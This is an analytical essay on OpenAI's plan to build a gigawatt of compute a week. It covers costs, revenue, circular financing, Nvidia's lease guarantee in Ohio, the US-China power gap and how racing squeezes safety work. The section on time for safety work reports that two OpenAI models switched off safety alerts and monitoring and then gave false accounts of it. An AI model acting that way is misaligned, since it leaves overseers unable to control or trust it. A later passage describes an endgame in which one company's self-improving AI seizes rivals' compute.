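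Nvidia estimates total spending at $50 billion to $60 billion per gigawatt, according to Hong (2026), in *OpenAI data center deal with Nvidia comes in $145 billion lower*. This covers land, buildings, electrical equipment, cooling, networking and chips, with chips by far the largest item. Huang expects each generation of Nvidia systems at a planned campus in Ohio to bring in $150 billion to $200 billion. If he means the campus's first 4.25 gigawatts, that is $35 billion to $47 billion per gigawatt. Power costs much less. Deutscher (2026), in *OpenAI leases 10-gigawatt AI data center campus from SoftBank’s SB Energy*, gives $33 billion for the Ohio power plant and $4.2 billion for transmission lines, or less than $5 billion in total per gigawatt of computing load.

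At $50 billion per gigawatt, building one every week would cost $2.6 trillion a year, about 8 percent of US GDP. Altman hopes to bring the price down to around $20 billion, which would cut the bill to about $1 trillion a year. He said capital costs could halve over time, but *Altman touts trillion-dollar AI vision as OpenAI restructures to chase scale* (Seetharaman, 2025) notes that he did so "without saying how".

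OpenAI could cut the cost by paying less to Nvidia. Nvidia reported a gross margin of 75 percent for the quarter to July 2026, so its gross profit on a $40 billion order would be about $30 billion. OpenAI could keep some of that money by using the chips it is designing with Broadcom. But Broadcom will want a margin too, and cheaper chips help only if they do as much useful work per unit of electricity as Nvidia's.

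Even after the fleet stopped growing, and with no new buildings, replacing 52 gigawatts of old chips a year would still cost $1.8 trillion to $2.4 trillion at Huang's apparent prices.

### Is compute the key to revenue?

Altman wrote that more compute is "the literal key to increasing revenue". Friar's figures from January 2026 look, at first, like strong support:

| Year | Compute | Annualised revenue | Revenue per gigawatt |
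|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 | 0.2 GW | $2 billion | $10 billion |
| 2024 | 0.6 GW | $6 billion | $10 billion |
| 2025 | 1.9 GW | Over $20 billion | About $10.5 billion |

Altman seems to expect a similar ratio at a larger scale. He said on the October livestream that OpenAI would eventually need "hundreds of billions a year in revenue", and 30 gigawatts at $10 billion each would bring in $300 billion.

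But compute and revenue would also rise together if better models and a famous product brought in customers and OpenAI ordered capacity to match. The claim is stronger if OpenAI has to turn paying work away, because then an extra gigawatt earns money as soon as it opens. Altman has often said that it does. OpenAI's price cuts in July 2026 fit this less well, since a company short of capacity has little reason to cut prices. The efficiency gains OpenAI described were much smaller than its 80 percent price cut for GPT-5.6 Luna, so competition may explain more of that cut.

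Even if compute limits revenue, more revenue may not bring profit. A gigawatt that costs $50 billion and brings in $10 billion a year needs five years of revenue to match its construction cost, before OpenAI pays for electricity, interest or staff. By then many of the chips may need replacing. If the gigawatt cost $20 billion, it would take two years. The plan therefore depends heavily on the price cut that Altman has not explained, or on earning much more from each gigawatt. Average revenue per gigawatt understates what a gigawatt earns when it only serves customers, because some of OpenAI's compute goes to training. But OpenAI has to keep training models to keep those customers. OpenAI was still unprofitable in August 2026, according to State of AI.

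### The revised spending plans

In July 2026, OpenAI reportedly raised its projected spending on compute by 2030 by 25 percent, from $600 billion to $750 billion (Hess (2026), in *OpenAI compute spending to reportedly rise from US$600B to US$750B*). These figures probably aren't comparable with the $1.4 trillion Altman cited in November 2025, so the lower totals don't necessarily mean OpenAI has cut its plans. Altman described the $1.4 trillion as commitments over about eight years, to about 2033. It also seems to cover the full cost of building 30 gigawatts, regardless of who pays at first, whereas the newer figures cover only OpenAI's own spending. If a partner builds a data centre and leases it to OpenAI for 20 years, the whole cost counts towards the $1.4 trillion, but only the rent up to 2030 counts towards the newer figures.

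Friar published "Building abundant intelligence" a week later. Its title echoes Altman's post, but she writes that the objective "is not to build the most infrastructure", and she sets no gigawatt target. OpenAI uses technical and commercial milestones to help decide when a project goes ahead, and it may "own, partner, or buy" depending on what makes economic sense. Since OpenAI had just raised its spending plans, I read the essay as a promise to justify each project, not as a decision to build less.

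OpenAI still has a large funding gap. Spread evenly over 2026 to 2030, $750 billion is $150 billion a year, and OpenAI ended 2025 with annualised revenue of a little over $20 billion. The $110 billion funding round would cover about nine months at that rate. Spending will probably start lower and revenue is growing fast, so the gap in any one year may be smaller. But OpenAI will need outside money for years, and much of its outside money so far has come from companies that sell to it.

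### Circular financing

Critics call this kind of arrangement circular, because a supplier gives money to a customer who spends it on the supplier's products. Suppose Nvidia invests $10 billion in OpenAI. OpenAI uses the money to rent computing from Oracle, and Oracle spends $6 billion of it on Nvidia chips. At a 75 percent gross margin, Nvidia makes $4.5 billion in gross profit on the sale. It has bought $10 billion of OpenAI shares for a net $5.5 billion and also reports $6 billion of revenue.

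The amounts in this example are invented, but money does reach Nvidia by this route. In its August 2026 filing, Nvidia estimated that "one AI research and deployment company" had contributed a meaningful amount of its revenue by buying cloud services from Nvidia's customers. Nvidia did not name the company, but OpenAI describes itself in those words. Nvidia has also promised to buy $36 billion of cloud services from companies that buy its chips, a sum that shrinks as those companies find other customers.

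The worry is that such deals make demand look larger than it is. Fortune (2025) reports, for example, that Nvidia and Microsoft agreed to invest up to $15 billion in Anthropic, OpenAI's main rival, and that Anthropic agreed to buy $30 billion of computing from Microsoft. Daniel Newman, an analyst at the Futurum Group, said investors were asking whether the demand was real.

Nvidia's results are a fairly good answer for Nvidia itself. Its quarterly revenue rose 106 percent in a year to $96.2 billion, which Estrada (2026) called the toughest rebuttal yet to those who see a bubble. Nvidia's $30 billion investment in OpenAI is less than a third of that quarter's sales, so it can't explain most of Nvidia's growth. Chip sales are weaker evidence that the buildout will pay off, because many of the buyers are cloud companies that expect to rent the chips to OpenAI and its rivals. What people and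 businesses pay for AI matters most, and OpenAI earns a lot from them but far less than it plans to spend.

### Asking Washington for guarantees

In its September 2025 blueprint, OpenAI asked the US government to expand loan guarantees so that AI companies could "confidently purchase US-made chips at scale". It argued that chipmakers would invest in American factories if they were sure of having buyers, and that the US relied too heavily on chips from East Asia. It also listed lower financing costs for AI companies among the benefits. A guarantee would lower these costs because the guarantor takes on some of the lender's risk.

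The request got little attention until 5 November, when Friar told a Wall Street Journal conference that a federal backstop could help finance OpenAI's chips. A backstop is a third party's promise to cover losses if a borrower or tenant does not pay. David Sacks, the White House's adviser on AI, replied that there would be no federal bailout for AI. Friar wrote that OpenAI was not seeking a backstop for its infrastructure commitments and that the word had muddied her point. Altman then wrote that OpenAI did not have or want government guarantees for its data centres, and that taxpayers should not rescue companies that make bad decisions. He said the guarantees OpenAI had discussed were for chip factories.

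Altman's reply is hard to reconcile with the blueprint. Guarantees for factories would help chipmakers borrow, but the blueprint also proposed helping AI companies buy the chips. Chips make up most of the cost of an AI data centre, so guaranteeing those purchases would mean guaranteeing most of that cost. The case for public support of American chip factories is reasonable, but it doesn't require taxpayers to cover OpenAI's chip orders.

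### Nvidia's backstop in Ohio

Nine months later OpenAI got a backstop from Nvidia. On 17 August 2026 OpenAI announced a 20-year lease on a campus at a former uranium-enrichment plant in Pike County, Ohio. SB Energy, a SoftBank company, will build, own and operate the campus. OpenAI (2026) puts its size at about 8 gigawatts of IT capacity, with the first 800 megawatts due in 2028 and construction lasting until 2032. The 10 gigawatts often given in headlines is the planned power supply. Almost all the campus's chips will be Nvidia's, so most of the AMD and Broadcom chips will have to go elsewhere.

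SB Energy needs to borrow heavily, and OpenAI has no investment-grade credit rating to reassure lenders. Nvidia has therefore guaranteed part of the value of the leases on the first 4.25 gigawatts, up to $105 billion. In July, The Straits Times' *Nvidia in talks with OpenAI to guarantee $322b financing for data centre* (2026) relayed a report of talks on a $250 billion guarantee. Hong writes that Nvidia's shares fell about 4.5 percent during the day on that news.

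The $105 billion is the most Nvidia could have to pay, and none of it is construction spending. Data Center Frontier's *PORTS-Pike Takes Shape as an 8-GW AI Infrastructure Model* explains that Nvidia would generally pay the difference between a guaranteed minimum value and whatever a new tenant or a sale brings in. For example, if the minimum on one lease were $10 billion and a replacement lease were worth $7 billion, Nvidia would owe $3 billion.

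OpenAI has promised to reimburse Nvidia for anything it pays. State of AI points out that the promise falls due only after OpenAI has become insolvent or missed its rent, when it would be least able to pay. That is mostly right, though the promise could be worth something if OpenAI missed payments during a temporary cash shortage. State of AI also objects that a new tenant would be hardest to find in the conditions that would ruin OpenAI. I think this depends on why OpenAI failed. Few companies would want the campus if demand for AI collapsed, but if OpenAI lost its customers to Anthropic or Google, those companies would need somewhere to serve them.

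The deal also links the companies' losses. If OpenAI failed, Nvidia would lose a large customer and much of its $30 billion investment, and might owe money on the guarantee. SoftBank would lose money as a shareholder in OpenAI and as the owner of the landlord. Guarantees like this are easy to overlook because they don't appear as ordinary debt. Nvidia's earlier guarantees of its partners' leases were capped at a combined total of only $3.5 billion, according to State of AI.

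The risk to Nvidia and OpenAI builds up slowly. Nvidia's guarantee grows as each of nine data centres opens, shrinks as OpenAI pays its rent, and ends if OpenAI earns a satisfactory credit rating. OpenAI starts paying only when completed capacity is available. If demand falls short before 2028, the two companies will have lost relatively little on the site, although SB Energy and its lenders will have spent money on construction.

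The guarantee covers only land, power and buildings, and the chips will cost much more. The Wall Street Journal reported separate talks in July about financing the chips with as much as $350 billion. In August, Nvidia also signed memorandums with large investors, including Apollo and BlackRock, aimed at raising more than $500 billion for AI infrastructure across the industry. Nvidia cautions in its filing that the memorandums "may not lead to definitive agreements".

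## Competition with China and among AI companies

Altman wrote in *Abundant Intelligence* that other countries are building chip factories and energy production "much faster than we are", and that OpenAI wants to help reverse that trend. The most advanced chip factories are mostly in Taiwan and South Korea, which are American partners. China is the rival in energy, and OpenAI compared it with the United States in its blueprint "Electrons Are Destiny".

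OpenAI writes that China added 429 gigawatts of generating capacity in 2024, or more than eight a week. China also had 33 nuclear reactors under construction, while the United States had none. OpenAI calls this difference the "electron gap" and argues that it could end the United States' lead in AI. It uses this argument to ask Washington for faster permits, equipment priority and loan guarantees. The company also describes AI infrastructure as a contest between two political systems, in which the countries that export data centres, chips and models will set standards for everyone else.

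OpenAI argues in the blueprint that free societies build infrastructure because people want it, while China builds it because its leaders order it. But OpenAI asks the government to move AI companies to the front of the queue for transformers, which would also be a government deciding who gets what. And in November 2026, many American voters chose to restrict data centres.

### The electron gap

The gap between China and the United States in new power capacity grew after the blueprint came out. China added 543 gigawatts in 2025, according to The Star's *China added record wind and solar power in 2025, data shows* (2026). The United States added 53 gigawatts, its most since 2002, including 15 gigawatts of batteries, according to the EIA's *New U.S. electric generating capacity expected to reach a record high* (2026).

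About 80 percent of the generating capacity China added in 2025 was wind and solar, which have low capacity factors. Xinhua's *China's newly installed wind, solar power capacity up 22 pct in 2025* (2026) puts them at 47.3 percent of the country's capacity but only 22 percent of its output. At those yields, the 543 gigawatts China added would deliver an average of a little over 100 gigawatts, by a rough calculation. That is still about twice what the AI infrastructure built by Altman's factory in a year would draw. Adjusting for capacity factors does little to narrow the gap between China and the United States, because most of what the United States added was solar panels and batteries.

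China has added generating capacity more slowly in 2026. It had 4,160 gigawatts at the end of October, according to Xinhua's *截至10月底全国累计发电装机容量达41.6亿千瓦* (2026). Subtracting earlier official totals gives about 270 gigawatts added in ten months, compared with about 400 in the same months of 2025. Yicai's *国家能源局：截至10月底全国累计发电装机容量41.6亿千瓦 同比增长10.9%* (2026) reports that the average plant ran for the equivalent of 2,406 full-load hours in the first ten months of 2026, 214 fewer than a year earlier. Capacity grew 10.9 percent, but because plants ran for fewer hours, output rose only about 2 percent. Some of the new capacity is therefore replacing output from existing plants or standing idle.

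American developers planned to add 86 gigawatts of capacity in 2026. In the first half of the year they completed about 11.5 of solar, 8.2 of batteries and 2.7 of fossil-fuel plants, according to Goodlede's *Utility-Scale Solar Led US Power Plant Additions in First Half of 2026*. Even with wind, they had probably completed well under half of the planned total, though many projects finish in December. EcoPortal's *EE. UU. tiene 186 GW de proyectos eléctricos planificados sin construcción iniciada* (2026) reports that only a third of planned US capacity was under construction in October. Taylor and Reolfi's *An Inflection Point for the U.S. Power Sector* (2026), written for the Environmental Defense Fund, finds that planned clean power is growing more slowly than in 2024, while new gas plants face a shortage of turbines.

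### Power or chips?

China's advantage in electricity has not given it the lead in AI computing. Almost three-quarters of advanced AI computing clusters were in the United States in May 2025, according to the Carnegie Endowment (2026). Reuters' *China's power edge brings mixed AI blessings* concludes that the panic over the electricity gap "looks overblown", because American export controls on chips still hold China back. It cites an estimate by the research firm Bernstein that Chinese companies will invest $147 billion in AI in 2027, less than analysts expect Amazon alone to spend on all its capital projects that year.

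China makes AI chips, but it needs more of them to do the same work as Nvidia's. RAND's *China's AI Models Are Closing the Gap* (2025) estimated that matching 100,000 of Nvidia's B200 chips might take 300,000 of Huawei's Ascend 910Cs. Chinese hardware has been catching up, but Blablová and Rahman's *Why China isn't about to leap ahead of the West on compute* finds that the country's top developers still rely mainly on Nvidia.

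China's cheap electricity makes up for little of its weakness in chips. In *AI's bottleneck is power*, Ma compares a Huawei system with an Nvidia one and finds that the electricity for a given amount of computing costs about 40 percent more in China, because the Huawei system uses much more power. Chinese data centres pay around three cents per kilowatt-hour, about half what many American ones pay, according to *Leaders are hoping it will make up for its weakness in chips*. For a gigawatt running all year, that saves about $260 million, which is small compared with the roughly $50 billion needed to build it.

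A shortage of power is a more serious problem than a high price, since chips can't run without electricity. Reuters cites a Morgan Stanley estimate that American data centres will be 44 gigawatts short between 2025 and 2028. David Fishman, an expert on Chinese electricity, told Fortune (2025) that supply isn't even in question in China. The strongest reason to worry about the gap is that China may solve its chip problem within several years, and the United States would need about that long to build the power stations and transmission lines it lacks. Reuters allows that the gap may slow OpenAI and others while Chinese companies catch up in chips.

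China also has trouble getting power to where it is needed. Much of its wind and solar is in the west, far from the cities that use the most AI. The government encouraged companies to build data centres there, but the network connections were too slow for many tasks that need an immediate answer, and some of the data centres were only 20 percent used.

Even so, RAND's report describes Chinese models as closing the gap with American ones. According to the report, America's larger advantage is how many AI "workers" it can run at once. If so, a country with equally good models but less compute can do much less with them.

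### China as an argument for policy

OpenAI had cited the rivalry with China when asking for favourable policy even before it wrote about electricity. In the company's submission to the White House that March, Lehane (2025) warned that China's Communist Party was determined to overtake the United States by 2030. He asked for federal protection from state AI laws, naming California's SB 1047 as an example, and for the freedom to train models on copyrighted material. He argued that Chinese companies would ignore such rules, so only their American competitors would be burdened by them.

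In January 2026, Lehane published an "AI populist" agenda, which included the line that America "must continue to outcompete China". Lapowsky, who quotes it in *The “guerilla warrior” who taught OpenAI to fight*, also reports that Lehane gave input on the creation of Leading the Future, a political fund that opposes state AI laws and the politicians behind them.

OpenAI would gain from all of these policies, but the gap is real. Faster permits and new transmission lines would narrow it. Priority for scarce equipment would add little power until manufacturers expand, and relief from state safety laws would add none.

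### How companies come to race

A public target like a gigawatt a week can push rival companies to build faster too. The theory is that executives believe compute determines how good their models are and how much they can sell, so when one company announces a huge target, the others match it to avoid falling behind. They would sign long leases and chip orders, and then need to release products quickly to pay for them.

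There is good evidence that more compute makes models more capable. Lehane's submission gives the rule that a model's intelligence roughly equals the logarithm of the resources used to train and run it. If so, going from 2 gigawatts to 20 brings the same improvement as going from 20 to 200. Having twice a rival's compute gives only about 30 percent of the advantage of having ten times as much, so a lead in gigawatts produces a much smaller lead in intelligence. OpenAI answers that each equal step in intelligence is worth far more than the last, but it presents this as a belief. The evidence that more compute increases revenue is weaker, since OpenAI's sales and compute could have risen together for other reasons.

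Fortune's *Fears over $828 billion AI capex spending spree* reported in October 2026 that Amazon plans about $220 billion of capital spending for 2026, Alphabet up to $205 billion, Microsoft about $170 billion and Meta up to $145 billion. The total of up to $740 billion is about 80 percent more than the roughly $410 billion they spent in 2025. It is hard to say how much of this is a response to OpenAI. Amazon, Microsoft and Google's parent Alphabet also rent computing to other companies, including OpenAI and Anthropic, so some of their spending is to meet customers' orders rather than to keep up with a rival. Asia Society's *Misdiagnosing the U.S.–China AI Race* attributes much of the industry's spending to the belief that whoever wins the AI race will gain a lasting, decisive advantage. It disputes that belief, arguing that AI has no finish line and that America's nuclear monopoly lasted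 only four years.

The last step in the argument, that fixed costs lead to hasty releases, is the least certain. OpenAI earned about $10 billion per gigawatt in 2025, so leaving a gigawatt idle would lose it over $800 million a month in revenue while it still paid rent. But a company that delays a new model can usually keep its data centres busy running the old one. OpenAI was also working to put safety measures in place before its next major release in October 2026, according to 龙, in *Altman提出AI发展的三条“终局之路*. Commitments probably do create pressure to release, but companies can resist it.

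Some evidence suggests that competition affects what AI companies do about safety. A guest on the podcast Limitless recalled asking Altman about security and safety measures that OpenAI seemed to lack. Altman reportedly replied that he wished Google "wouldn't race us so hard". On Cheeky Pint in October 2026, John Collison compared AI companies' work on hacking skills to a comedy sketch with the line "We urge you, to urge us to stop". Altman told him the sketch was funny "because it was so true".

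### Time for safety work

The safety objection to building this fast is that it gives researchers less time to make models safe. They have to test each new model, find out why it misbehaves and check that their fixes work. According to Lehane's submission, the calendar time needed to improve a model keeps falling. Unless safety research speeds up as much, each generation of models will have more unsolved safety problems than the last.

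OpenAI has already had failures that it could not explain. Huxiu's *Sam Altman内部讨论超级智能治理三条路径 并称OpenAI不能主动失去竞争优势* (2026) reports that OpenAI disclosed in October 2026 that two of its models had wrongly switched off safety alerts and monitoring while helping to repair systems, and had then given false accounts of what they had done. The article also reports that Altman had told staff the industry had too few workable ideas for slowing down.

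Data centres do not have to make this worse. A company can use them to serve existing models, monitor its agents or run safety experiments. A campus leased today also may not open for two years. The objection applies more strongly to a company that plans to use each new gigawatt to train a more capable model as soon as it can.

If OpenAI reached 250 gigawatts and its rivals did not, one company would control far more of the world's compute. Altman has worried publicly about control of AI becoming concentrated, as Wheatley (2026) reported in *Sam Altman voices fears that control of AI could be centered*, and he opposes a single superintelligence. His defenders can reply that abundant compute spreads power by giving more people access to AI, but access to a service doesn't give its users control over it.

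Another reply is that a company that holds back gives its lead to a less careful competitor. Anthropic makes a version of this argument about countries in a May 2026 policy paper, calling it "essential" for the United States and its allies to stay ahead of authoritarian governments such as China's (quoted in Backer, 2026). Astral Codex Ten's *Why AI Safety Won't Make America Lose The Race With China* answers that safety measures are too small a burden to decide that race. This is persuasive for testing and monitoring, but less so for a pause of many months, which could matter if Chinese models are close behind. The worry is stronger between American companies, because customers can switch to a rival's model within days.

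### Altman's three endings and Anthropic's delay

In mid-October 2026, Altman described to OpenAI's staff three proposals for how AI development could end safely. The Information's *Altman Describes Three Endgames for AI* first reported the proposals, and 龙 gives the details. The first would have an international body modelled on the International Atomic Energy Agency enforce safety standards. The second would in effect merge the main AI companies into something like CERN, the European physics laboratory. Altman called it the "Demis" plan, after Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind. In the third, the first company whose AI could improve itself would use its economic power to take computing away from everyone else. Altman said it "melts everyone else's GPUs", and named this plan after the AI safety theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky.

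Altman favours the international body. He called the third ending obviously bad and said he had included it only for completeness. He wants OpenAI to decide within a year which path to push for, but said it could not give ground to competitors in the meantime.

The gigawatt plan suits Altman's preferred outcome in one respect. In 2023 he and two OpenAI colleagues proposed an agency that could track computing power and energy use, and gigawatt campuses would be hard to hide from satellites. But the plan also gives OpenAI a reason to delay accepting limits, because the larger its lead in compute, the more it would give up. Competitors that are behind have their own reasons to refuse a freeze.

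Anthropic chose to slow down without waiting for an agreement. On 30 November its chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* that the company had delayed pretraining, the first and largest stage of training, for its next model by at least six weeks, until January. He said the company would spend the time on security and alignment, and that no incident had prompted the delay. Smaller-scale research continues. Anthropic has also paused general release of new frontier models until its filters against misuse improve, despite its large computing bills.

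Forecasters at the AI Futures Project estimated in *Reacting to Dario's 'We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2'* (2026) that the training delay would postpone dangerous capabilities by a median of 2 to 3 days. This supports Altman's view that one company can do little by stopping alone. But the estimate doesn't show that a short delay would make a company lose its lead, and Anthropic may still learn something in six weeks that makes its next model safer.
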